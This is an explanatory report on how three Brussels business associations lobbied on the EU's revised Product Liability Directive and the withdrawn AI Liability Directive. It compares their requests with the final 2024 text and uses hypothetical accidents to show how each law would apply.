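# How DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe and BusinessEurope lobbied on EU liability rules for AI and software

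## The three associations and the two laws proposed in 2022

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed two laws on who pays when software or artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm. One would replace the Product Liability Directive (PLD), which since 1985 has made producers pay for harm caused by defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), was new and would help people suing over harm involving AI when they had to prove that somebody was at fault. The EU adopted the new PLD in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AILD in October 2025.

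Business associations including DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe and BusinessEurope lobbied on both proposals. These three have different members and did not always want the same thing.

### The associations

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association for the digital industry. A U.S. Senate lobbying disclosure describes it as representing "leading US and EU technology companies", with an interest in American policy on AI, cybersecurity and digital trade. Its members are companies and national digital trade associations. Powerbase's *DigitalEurope*, a wiki page with entries from about 2015, put the number of company members at around 60, including Google.

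CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade association for technology companies. LobbyControl, which campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, counts CCIA among the business associations affiliated with "Big Tech", its term for companies such as Meta, Amazon and Apple, in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). "Affiliated" is LobbyControl's own description and does not necessarily mean that a company is a CCIA member.

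BusinessEurope is a general business association whose members are national federations of companies and employers. It therefore represents companies that sell AI, companies that only use it, and manufacturers that build software into machines. It also represents employers in the EU's formal talks with trade unions.

All three associations are listed in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their own spending and staff. According to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, which republishes register data, BusinessEurope declared between €6,000,000 and €6,499,999 in lobbying spending for 2023 and the equivalent of 31 full-time lobbyists. Eighteen of its lobbyists held passes to the European Parliament. In May 2026 it was still declaring at least €6 million, and LobbyControl credited it with around 600 high-level meetings with the Commission since 2014,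 more than any other single lobby group. The spending figures cover all of BusinessEurope's lobbying, from trade to social policy, and don't show how much it spent on the liability files.

CCIA declared far less lobbying spending for 2018, between €400,000 and €499,999, with four full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*. That was four years before both proposals, so the figure is a poor guide to what CCIA spent on them. DigitalEurope files its declarations under register number 64270747023-20, which appears on its *Memorandum* (2025), a letter asking members to approve its 2026 budget. LobbyControl considers the whole register unreliable because it has too few staff to check what organisations enter.

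### Strict and fault-based liability

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Under fault-based liability, she has to show that somebody breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the collision. For example, the delivery company may have sent the robot into a street against its operating instructions. If everyone involved took reasonable care, she gets no compensation, even if the robot drove badly.

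The PLD is a strict liability law, so the pedestrian need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must still prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, which can be hard when the defect is in the robot's software. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, the law professor Hacker (2023) describes liability under the proposed PLD as only "supposedly" strict.

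Claims under the PLD coexist with claims under national fault-based rules. The national rules apply to more defendants and cover more types of damage than the PLD does, and they cover services as well as products, but they require the claimant to prove fault.

### The 1985 PLD

The original law, Directive 85/374/EEC or "the 1985 PLD", requires compensation for physical injury and for property damage worth €500 or more. Under the development-risk defence, a producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive lets member states opt out of this defence.

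The 1985 Product Liability Directive was designed for physical goods. It defined a product as a movable item, plus electricity, and did not mention software. Software embedded in a physical product fits that definition fairly well, because a robot, for example, is a movable item and bad code makes it defective. Standalone software, such as an app or a cloud service, is not part of a physical object, so it was unclear whether a court would call it a product.

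In 2018 the Commission evaluated the directive and found it effective on the whole. But it was legally unclear how the directive's decades-old definitions applied to software or to devices that depend on digital services. The evaluation also found that injured people struggled to prove their case when the product was complex, such as a medicine or an AI-enabled device, and that the €500 threshold shut out too many claims.

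### The proposed new PLD

The European Commission's *Proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2022) covers standalone software, but does not extend compensation to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software. The Commission had also considered a narrower option that covered only the software and digital services a physical product needs in order to work. It considered making producers prove that their products were not defective and abolishing the development-risk defence at the same time. It decided against both because a reversed burden of proof would expose manufacturers to much higher liability risks and could hamper innovation.

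The proposed Product Liability Directive would treat software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer as the manufacturer. The Commission gave operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples. Source code would be excluded as "pure information", as would free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, could count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls its supply.

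A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Commission proposed removing that defence where the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The proposed Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury and damage to property, as well as medically recognised harm to psychological health and the loss or corruption of data. It removes the €500 threshold for property damage. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use exclusively for work.

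**Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. The defendant could also have to compile new documents from evidence it already holds.

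**Presumptions.** The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causal link, but in certain situations the court would take one of these as proved unless the defendant disproves it. This is a rebuttable presumption. The court would presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred; or
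- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court would also presume that it caused the damage, provided the damage is typical of such a defect.

A further presumption, which matters most for AI, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court can then presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must first show that the product contributed to the damage and that the element to be presumed is likely. The injured pedestrian would not have to explain how the robot's AI works, or why that makes her case hard to prove. The manufacturer could contest the difficulty of proof, the likelihood of the defect or causal link, and the presumption itself.

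The proposed Product Liability Directive kept the development-risk defence but would end member states' right to opt out of it. Manufacturers could not exclude their liability by contract, and national law could not cap it. Liability would end ten years after the product went on the market, or fifteen if an injury was slow to appear.

The Commission expected modest costs. It estimated that the wider scope would raise producers' insurance premiums across the EU by €4.35 million to €8.69 million a year, and that making claims easier to prove and loosening the limits on them would add €14.35 million to €28.71 million. Its estimates of the extra compensation were too wide to be of much use. For the changes to proof and claims, they ranged from €0.20 million to €43.54 million a year.

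### The proposed AILD

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered the claims that the PLD leaves to national law. The table is based on Hacker's comparison and the two proposals.

| | Proposed PLD | Proposed AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | EU law, no proof of fault | National law, with proof of fault |
| Source of the harm | Any product, including software and AI | AI systems only |
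| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals, companies and public bodies |
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Manufacturers, professional users and consumers |
| Damage | Death, injury, property, data | Whatever national law compensates, potentially including financial loss and breaches of fundamental rights |
| Freedom for member states | Almost none | They may keep rules that favour claimants more |

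The AILD would have changed the rules of proof. It would not have created a new ground for suing anyone, and it left the definition of fault to existing law. When a person's mistake causes harm through an AI system, the victim may be unable to show how. That problem does not arise when a person merely acts on an AI system's advice, and the AILD would not have applied in such cases.

**Article 3** concerned evidence about high-risk AI systems. The category comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was itself still a proposal in 2022. Providers of such systems, meaning roughly the companies that develop them or market them under their own name, have to keep documentation and logs. The AI Act gave injured people no right to see these records, and Article 3 would have opened a way to them. Assume that the delivery robot counts as high-risk:

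1. The pedestrian asks the provider, or the delivery company that uses the robot, for the relevant evidence.
2. If they refuse, she can go to court, even before she has sued anyone. She must present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible.
3. The court can order disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. Once she has sued, it can also order the preservation of evidence. It can turn to a company that she is not suing only after she has made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.
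4. If a defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can rebut this.

Refusing the pedestrian's first, private request carries no such penalty. The presumption applies only in a lawsuit, when the defendant fails to comply with a court order.

**Article 4** concerned causation. It would have let a court presume the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do, on three conditions:

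1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant has proved that this output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

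The Commission's example of the second condition was a breach of a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area, followed by damage outside that area. If the delivery company let its robot leave its permitted area and the robot then hit the pedestrian, she would not have to explain how being in the wrong street led the software to drive on. Failing to file paperwork or register with an authority would not meet the condition. Even with the presumption, she must prove that the robot's decision caused her injury, and usually prove the fault as well.

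The conditions for the presumption varied with the defendant. Only a breach of certain AI Act requirements would count as fault by the provider of a high-risk system, namely those on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, security, and prompt correction of a system that breaks the rules. A professional user of a high-risk system would be at fault for ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data. People using AI privately would face the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

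For AI that is not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. For high-risk AI, a defendant could block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. Any defendant could also overturn the presumption, most obviously by proving that its own mistake could not have caused the harm. For example, the delivery company might use logs to show that the robot misjudged the pedestrian for a reason unrelated to the street it was in.

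In 2020, Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission instead promised to consider it, together with compulsory insurance, in a review five years after the deadline for national laws.

### How a directive becomes law

The Commission proposes a directive, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must then agree on a single text. They usually do this in negotiations with the Commission called trilogues. Each member state then writes the directive into its own law, which is called transposition.

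According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the legal affairs committee (JURI) led the preparation of Parliament's position on the AILD. The German member Axel Voss was rapporteur, responsible for drafting the committee's report. The internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) had the right to give opinions. JURI and IMCO shared the lead on the PLD.

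## The campaign against strict liability for software, 2022 to 2024

All three associations began by arguing that the 1985 PLD worked and needed little change. The Commission consulted the public before drafting its proposals. In its response, *CCIA Responds to EU consultation on Civil liability and AI* (2021), CCIA Europe opposed extending the law to standalone software, software updates or psychological harm, and saw no evidence that the burden of proof put consumers at a disadvantage. In *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (January 2022), its own response, BusinessEurope argued that physical products should remain the basis of the law and suggested clearer guidance on embedded software. Two days after the Commission published its proposals, DigitalEurope (2022) said that only "very minimal updates" were needed.

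The proposal went well beyond that, and in 2023 the associations turned to its details.

### Positions and alliances

DigitalEurope took the mildest position on software. In *Creating a proportionate Product Liability Directive* (2023), it asked only that any wider definition of a product be "clear and proportionate". It was firmer on damage, where it wanted to exclude data loss and psychological harm altogether and to keep and update the monetary thresholds of the 1985 law.

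BusinessEurope commented on the proposal article by article in *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (14 April 2023). It wanted strict liability for embedded software only, which would have excluded apps and cloud services. If AI had to stay in the Product Liability Directive, BusinessEurope wanted only high-risk systems covered.

Until the autumn of 2023, CCIA Europe wanted the law to exclude all standalone software. By then both Parliament and the Council had decided to include software. In its recommendations for the trilogues, *Supporting innovation and maintaining liability balance* (2023), CCIA Europe still thought it would have been "more effective to remove all standalone software", but it now asked that the law cover software in proportion to how essential the software is to the product that contains it or connects to it. This concession was smaller than it looks, because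 the limit could have restored much of the original exclusion. An app that works on its own isn't essential to any other product.

CCIA Europe signed a joint letter dated 24 May 2023 with other technology associations, including BSA, which represents software companies, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The letter, BSA's *Negotiations on the Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), asked legislators to leave software, AI applications and services out of the revised directive. Neither DigitalEurope nor BusinessEurope signed it.

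Eight days earlier, BusinessEurope had signed a different statement, EuroCommerce's *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness* (2023). The other signatories, listed in Insurance Europe's *Proposed PLD revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness* (2023), came from sectors such as medicines, medical devices, retail and insurance. The signatories asked for "more investigation" into the effects of including software, which is weaker than asking for it to be left out.

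DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope and ten other bodies signed Insurance Europe's letter of 20 October 2023, *Product Liability Directive* (2023), which repeated the request for more investigation. CCIA Europe is not among its signatories. Six days later, CCIA Europe and seven technology associations signed another letter, *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), which accepted that the law would cover software but asked for limits.

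### Software and physical harm

A month before the proposals came out, CCIA Europe and its allies made their fullest case against covering standalone software in a letter to two commissioners, ZPP's *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework* (2022). They argued that standalone software "cannot physically act upon any person or physical property" and so would not cause injury or property damage. The letter of May 2023 contained a slightly different version of the argument, that software can do material harm only as part of a tangible product.

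The fact that code needs hardware to hurt anyone doesn't mean its developer should escape liability. A brake pad can't hurt anyone until somebody fits it to a car, yet product liability law still holds the manufacturer of a defective component liable. The code and the hardware may also come from different companies. Suppose a homeowner buys an app to control another company's boiler, and a bug in the app makes the boiler overheat. If the law covered only embedded software, the homeowner could sue the boiler manufacturer, whose product followed the app's commands and may not have been defective, but would need to prove fault to hold the app's developer liable.

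Software can also delete a person's files without injuring anyone. The argument covers this case only if data loss doesn't count as damage, and CCIA Europe was also asking for data loss to be excluded.

The same coalition had a better argument about how developers make software. It said that bugs are inherent in the work and that software has no fixed state when it goes on sale, because developers keep changing it. A law that judges a product as it left the factory does fit software badly. The coalition also feared that liability for updates would discourage companies from issuing them and so shorten the lives of devices.

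The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that change after sale by making manufacturers liable for defects that arise while a product is within their control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates. A bug makes a product defective only if the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because a manufacturer that keeps the ability to update a product also keeps more of the liability.

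BusinessEurope worried that strict liability would spread from products to services. It pointed to *Krone*, in which the EU Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. It argued that if printed advice falls outside the law, digital advice should too. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), partly adopts this position. Its recitals, which explain the articles and guide how courts read them, exclude information such as e-books, media files and source code, but cover digital services that a product depends on, such as temperature control for a smart fridge.

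The text on software moved further from the associations' position during the negotiations. The European Commission's draft recital mentioned software on a device or in the cloud. The final recital also mentions software as a service, which BusinessEurope had asked to exclude by name.

### Undefined terms

In its paper, BusinessEurope asked a lot of questions about wording, many of them good. It asked what an "obvious malfunction" is and how it differs from a defect. It also asked whether a psychiatrist's bill proves "medically recognised" harm, or whether the claimant must have a disorder described in the medical literature. In the October letter, DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope and their co-signatories objected most to the phrase "excessive difficulties", which allows a presumption in complex cases. They called it vague and said it would let claimants succeed "without strong evidence".

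The 1985 law also relies on a vague phrase, the safety that a person is entitled to expect, which courts have spent decades interpreting. The May statement praised that case law. Precise definitions can become outdated, as the 1985 definition of a product did once software arrived.

Still, new vague terms create uncertainty that old ones no longer do. The articles of the final directive do not define "excessive difficulties", so courts in 27 member states will interpret it separately until the Court of Justice settles its meaning. Companies will have to insure themselves in the meantime.

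BusinessEurope succeeded in getting "misuse" deleted from the list of circumstances that courts consider when they decide whether a product is defective. The final article refers only to "reasonably foreseeable use", though a court may still find some misuse foreseeable. BusinessEurope failed to get a product's ability to keep learning after its release removed from the same list. It thought that provision belonged in AI legislation.

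### Easier proof or a reversed burden

BusinessEurope wrote that the proposals created a situation of "guilty until proven innocent", and it signed the May statement objecting that defendants would have to "prove a negative". CCIA Europe argued more narrowly in its trilogue recommendations that letting complexity alone trigger the presumption would reverse the burden of proof for nearly all technology, because nearly all of it is complex.

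The Commission's proposal already required more than complexity before a court could presume an element of the claim that the claimant couldn't prove. Article 10 of the final directive adds that the claimant must still face excessive difficulties in proving that element after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The claimant must also show that the element is likely, and the defendant can rebut the presumption.

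But the industry has a point about rebuttal. If an AI system is so opaque that its own developer can't explain what it did, the developer has to rebut the claimant's presumption of defect without understanding the system, so the presumption will probably decide the outcome. The underlying disagreement is over who should bear the loss when nobody can establish the cause. The case for putting it on the developer is that the developer, unlike the injured person, chose to sell the system, has the logs and can spread the cost over all its customers.

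*Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, considers the law from the injured person's side and says that after almost forty years it "urgently needs to be adapted" to digital risks. Its example of a defective product is a hair dryer that overheats and catches fire. The owner can take the burnt hair dryer to an engineer, but the user of a cloud service can't do the same because the evidence is on the company's servers.

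Disclosure also mattered greatly to both sides. BusinessEurope called the Commission's disclosure rules "entirely unacceptable" and warned of "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand piles of documents in the hope of finding something. It added that a claimant could obtain the evidence and then drop the case. It proposed limiting disclosure to specific documents that the defendant had readily at hand. DigitalEurope suggested a presumption that material is confidential, backed by fines. The final text keeps the Commission's safeguards largely unchanged.

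In October 2023 all three associations also asked that defendants be able to demand evidence from claimants, and the final directive allows it. They can't take much credit for this, because Parliament's committees had already put it into their text on 9 October, by 33 votes to 2, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New directive for product liability gains EU committee approval*. BusinessEurope had not included the idea in its April amendments.

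Parliament wanted the presumption to apply if claimants showed that a defect was *possible*, which the October letter criticised. The final text requires that a defect be *likely*, as the Commission had proposed, rather than the "substantial likelihood" CCIA Europe wanted. It also drops the Commission's separate requirement that claimants show the product contributed to the damage, which left industry worse off on that point than under the proposal it had opposed.

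### Insurance, litigation and innovation

The associations predicted that making it easier to claim compensation would raise insurance and legal costs, which would discourage companies from developing products in Europe. BusinessEurope was especially worried about outside investors who pay for mass lawsuits in return for a share of the compensation. The October letter added that small companies would settle weak claims because they couldn't afford to fight them.

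ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, wrote that liability premiums would rise by 25% on average. It took this figure from the Commission, called it rough and said that the effect would vary greatly between companies. The Commission's estimates look much less alarming in euros, totalling at most €37.4 million a year in extra premiums across the whole EU.

ECIPE also argued that insurers would struggle to price the risk, because it is often impossible to say who in a software supply chain was at fault. That may be right, but it is also a good argument for strict liability, because an injured customer can't prove who was at fault if industry specialists can't find out. ECIPE recommended keeping strict liability for critical software that could do significant harm, and excluding data loss and psychological harm.

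The associations asserted that higher premiums would reduce innovation, but neither BusinessEurope's comments on the PLD nor CCIA Europe's trilogue recommendations gave a figure for lost investment or abandoned products. Much of the cost of an accident also exists under any liability rule. If the developer doesn't pay it, the injured person or her health insurer does. Legal fees, however, are an extra cost, so the associations' worry about weak claims and forced settlements is more convincing.

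BusinessEurope had better data on whether the old law was working, from the Commission's 2018 evaluation, which covered cases from 2000 to 2016. By BusinessEurope's account, about 60% of claims succeeded and courts rejected the other 40% because of problems with evidence, mostly in medicine. Parties settled 60 to 70% of cases. BusinessEurope concluded that the burden of proof was not a serious obstacle.

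The numbers don't support that conclusion. If four in ten claims fail over evidence, the burden of proof is a serious obstacle for those claimants. The evaluation also counted only claims that people made, so it omits anyone who gave up because the case looked impossible to prove. The data end before most of today's AI products existed, so they are weak evidence for either side on AI.

BusinessEurope also used the evaluation's finding that, in four out of five cases where people did not claim compensation, the reason was that their property damage fell below the €500 threshold. A consumer group would see this as a law that turns away most people with a loss, while a company would see a warning of how many small claims will arrive once the threshold is removed. BusinessEurope wanted to keep the threshold, though its Dutch member VNO declined to take a position.

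Legislators abolished the threshold anyway. Parliament had proposed a new one of €1,000 for data loss, which CCIA Europe supported and the October letter welcomed in principle, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogues. The final text instead excludes data that a person uses for work, even partly. The recitals give fear of excessive litigation as the reason, so the argument had some effect. They also state that a person who can restore the files for free from a backup has not necessarily suffered a material loss.

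### The development-risk defence

BusinessEurope called it "vital" to keep the development-risk defence for undiscoverable defects. CCIA Europe did not mention the defence in its trilogue recommendations or in the letters it signed in 2022 and 2023. When Parliament's committees adopted their position, CCIA Europe's *Revised Product Liability Rules Adopted by European Parliament Committees* (2023) called for more safeguards on "liability exemptions", but without naming any. The defence is also absent from the summary of DigitalEurope's March position and from the October letter. Perhaps CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope saw no need to ask for it, since the Commission had proposed to keep it.

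The defence now works differently for software, because the relevant knowledge can change after the sale. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in March 2027. Its vision system very occasionally mistakes a child for a shrub, and no test known anywhere would reveal this. In June 2028 a university publishes a test that does. The company still sends updates to its mowers, and in September it sends one that leaves the flaw in place.

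- **A child is injured in May 2028.** The defence should succeed, if the company can prove that nobody could have found the flaw. It isn't enough that its own engineers didn't know.
- **A child is injured in October 2028.** The defence should fail. The mower was still within the company's control and the test existed, whether or not anyone at the company had read about it.
- **The same October accident, but the mower can't receive updates.** The company's control ended with the sale, so only the knowledge of March 2027 counts and the defence should succeed.

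The last case supports CCIA Europe's warning that liability could discourage updates, at least where no other law requires them. The October case is less certain than it looks, because a company could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the date, so it only has to show that the flaw was undiscoverable at the time of sale. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the words about control pointless.

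The defence is also hard to apply to AI. Vision systems are widely known to make strange mistakes, even if nobody knew about a particular one before it caused an accident. If this general knowledge makes a flaw "discoverable", the defence gives AI developers little protection. Otherwise, it could excuse a great many accidents.

Article 18 of the final directive restored the national opt-out from the development risk defence, which the Commission had wanted to end. Where a country denies the defence, producers are liable even for defects that could not have been discovered when they supplied the product. A country that already denies it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may also introduce new exceptions, but they must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the country must notify the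 Commission and then wait up to six months. BusinessEurope had wanted the same rules everywhere. The defence survived, but countries can still differ on whether to allow it.

### The deal and the final text

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the revised Product Liability Directive on 14 December 2023. BusinessEurope (2023) complained that they had ignored fundamental concerns about litigation funding, the burden of proof and disclosure, and urged them to reconsider. CCIA Europe expected higher insurance costs, but welcomed the treatment of online marketplaces and conceded in *Revision of EU Product Liability Rules Leads to Significant Negative Consequences* (2023) that "the worst possible outcome was avoided". In *Product Liability Directive* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the inclusion of software but thought that the law still "fails to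 protect people from harms".

Some of the final terms were worse for producers than the Commission's proposal. Liability for injuries that are slow to appear now lasts 25 years, rather than the 15 that the Commission had proposed and BusinessEurope had supported. BusinessEurope did better on how soon the rules would apply. The Commission's draft would have applied them after 12 months, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), and BusinessEurope asked for at least two years.

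The verdicts below compare each request with the final directive. A "won" means that the text matches the request, whoever was responsible for it.

| Request | Final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Standalone software:** exclude it (BusinessEurope, CCIA Europe and allies) | Article 4 makes all software a product, and recital 13 includes cloud services | Lost |
| **Open-source software:** put the exemption in an article, not just a recital (BusinessEurope, CCIA Europe) | Article 2 exempts it when developed or supplied outside a commercial activity | Won |
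| **Psychological harm:** exclude it (DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope) or require serious, certified harm (CCIA Europe) | Article 6 covers medically recognised harm, and recital 21 adds medical certification | Partly won |
| **Data loss:** exclude it (DigitalEurope) or cover only irreversible damage above €1,000 (CCIA Europe) | Article 6 covers data not used for work, with no threshold | Lost on the threshold, partly won on scope |
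| **Disclosure by claimants too** (DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope, CCIA Europe) | Article 9 allows it if the defendant shows a need for the evidence | Won |
| **Test for presuming a defect:** require complexity and a "substantial likelihood" (CCIA Europe), or narrow it significantly (DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope) | Article 10 requires "excessive difficulties" and a likely defect, and drops Parliament's "possible" | Partly won |
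| **Development-risk defence:** keep it (BusinessEurope) | Article 11 keeps it, but Article 18 allows national opt-outs | Partly won |
| **At least two years for transposition** (BusinessEurope) | Article 22 sets a deadline of 9 December 2026, two years after the directive entered into force | Won |

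## From accepting the AI Liability Directive to calling it redundant, 2022 to January 2025

At first, the AILD attracted much less criticism than the PLD. CCIA Europe's *Product and AI Liability* (2022), a press release from the day the Commission published both proposals, directs nearly all its criticism at the PLD. It praises the Commission for taking account of progress on the AI Act and warns in general terms against "excessive regulation", but raises no specific objection to the AILD. This did not amount to support, since CCIA Europe's earlier consultation response had called the existing liability rules robust and warned that revising them could hamper AI.

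DigitalEurope's *New liability rules* (2022), published two days after the proposals, argued that there was too little evidence to justify "specific obligations for AI" and that there were "very few AI lawsuits". DigitalEurope wanted the same liability rules for AI as for any other technology.

BusinessEurope came closest to accepting the AILD. In its April 2023 paper, it supported a fault-based regime for AI "in principle", partly because it feared that courts in different countries would treat the same AI system differently. It conceded that the opacity of AI can make it hard to establish who is liable, and it welcomed the attempt to lighten the burden of proof for people and companies that use AI. But it complained that there was no "hard evidence" of a need for the law, and it wanted legislators to finish the AI Act first so that everyone would know what "high-risk" meant.

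BusinessEurope also wanted to use the AILD to keep some AI out of the PLD. It asked legislators to remove the reference to a product's ability to keep learning in the PLD's defect test, and to leave self-learning AI to the AI Act and the AILD. That would have helped producers greatly, because claimants under the AILD would normally have had to prove fault.

### BusinessEurope's limits on Articles 3 and 4

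Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. BusinessEurope asked legislators to:

- limit the evidence to the documentation, information and logs that the AI Act or related product laws already require;
- make potential claimants show a connection to the AI system or its developer, so that competitors couldn't use the rule to obtain valuable information; and
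- let companies refuse a request on reasonable grounds, before or during a lawsuit, without the refusal counting against them.

Limiting disclosure to AI Act records has some merit, since companies must keep them anyway and everyone would know what a claimant could request. But it would also prevent claimants from obtaining internal emails, including any in which engineers discussed the fault. The right to refuse would have weakened the disclosure rules more. If a refusal during the lawsuit couldn't count against the defendant, Article 3's main sanction, the presumption of a breach of duty, would have little effect. Companies could already argue that a request was disproportionate before the court ordered disclosure.

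BusinessEurope argued that Article 3 was disproportionate because compliance costs for high-risk systems could reach roughly 17% of total AI investment costs, with another 13.5% for conformity assessments, the checks a system must pass before it goes on sale. These figures come from a study of the AI Act and cover the cost of complying with that law, which a company bears whether or not anyone sues it. They don't measure the cost of liability. If anything, they weaken the objection to Article 3, because a company that has already paid to produce the records can disclose them fairly cheaply.

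Article 4 would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. BusinessEurope wanted this presumption only for high-risk systems, and only where the breach of the AI Act was relevant to the damage. The relevance condition would have changed little, since the proposal already required a breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Limiting the presumption to high-risk systems would have removed it for at least 85% of AI systems, based on a Commission estimate, cited by BusinessEurope, that 5 to 15% are high-risk. BusinessEurope justified this limit by saying that the AI Act imposes few duties on the rest.

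This request also undermined BusinessEurope's argument in the same paper that the PLD could safely limit strict liability to high-risk AI because the AILD eased the burden of proof for all AI systems. If both of its amendments had been adopted, neither strict liability nor the presumption would have applied to AI that is not high-risk. For example, if an AI-controlled thermostat that was not high-risk let the pipes freeze and burst, the homeowner would have had to prove fault and causation under national law without help from either directive.

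### The calls to drop the proposal

Work on the AILD stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent legislators an updated text in July 2024. The EU adopted the new PLD on 23 October. Less than two weeks later, DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the AILD "simply not needed now that the Product Liability Directive has been expanded" in the group's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024). She said a burden is easiest to remove before it is put in place.

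DigitalEurope's conclusion was almost the same as in 2022, but its reason had changed. It had previously argued that the old rules could handle AI with very small updates. Now it relied on a revision of the PLD that went far beyond the updates it had wanted.

On 17 January 2025 eight digital lobby groups told the Commission that the AILD would add a layer of regulation "that may not be necessary", according to Stieffatre's news report *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*, which does not name the groups. Twelve associations went further on 29 January and called for the directive to be withdrawn, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included CCIA Europe, BSA, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and associations for medicines and medical devices. Their call came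 the day after the Parliament's internal market committee held a "rather lively" debate on the proposal, as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported, and the day before the legal affairs committee held a hearing on it.

DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope did not sign. DigitalEurope had already stated its own view. BusinessEurope is not known to have publicly called for withdrawal in this period, so its published position remained conditional support for a fault-based regime.

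CCIA Europe had changed its position the most. It had spent most of 2022 and 2023 trying to keep standalone software out of the PLD, and it now cited the inclusion of software as a reason to drop the AILD. It had lost the argument over the PLD and could reasonably ask that its members not face a second law, but the AILD would be redundant only if the PLD covered the same harm.

### A car crash and a job application

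If a self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist and breaks his arm, the new PLD lets him sue the car's manufacturer or the developer of its driving software without proving that either was careless. If the technology is so complex that he can't prove the defect, the court may be able to presume it. The AILD would add very little for him, so DigitalEurope is right about this case.

The claim that the AILD was redundant is weaker if the facts change slightly. If the car swerves into a shop window, the company that owns the shop can't use the new PLD, because only individuals can claim. If the car has no defect but a taxi company sends it out in snow against the manufacturer's instructions, the new PLD does not make the taxi company liable merely for using the car. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the updated text of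 the AILD, describes the directive as covering "any type of damage and any type of victim" in claims based on the fault of any person. Both the shop owner and the cyclist could have used it, although they would still have needed to establish fault. In practice, compulsory motor insurance would probably pay for much of this damage, which makes cars a rather easy test for the associations.

A job applicant whom an AI recruitment tool wrongly rejects is in a worse position, because the new PLD doesn't compensate her for the salary she might have earned. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by the European Law Institute, an independent legal research organisation, confirms that the directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage, and lost opportunities in life. If the rejection caused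 depression, she might get compensation for that, but not for missing out on the job.

The AILD would have helped the applicant find out what happened. In an explanation published by EUbusiness, the Commission gave AI recruitment as an example of when a court could order disclosure. If she could show that the developer had broken the AI Act's rules on training data, the court could also have presumed that this breach influenced the tool's decision to reject her. But she might still have received nothing, because the AILD left it to national law to decide which losses deserve compensation, and many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss outside a contract.

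The signatories of the January statement could answer her case better with the other laws they listed than with the PLD. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial harm from unlawful use of their personal data and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. EU equality law, which the signatories didn't mention, also helps, because once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

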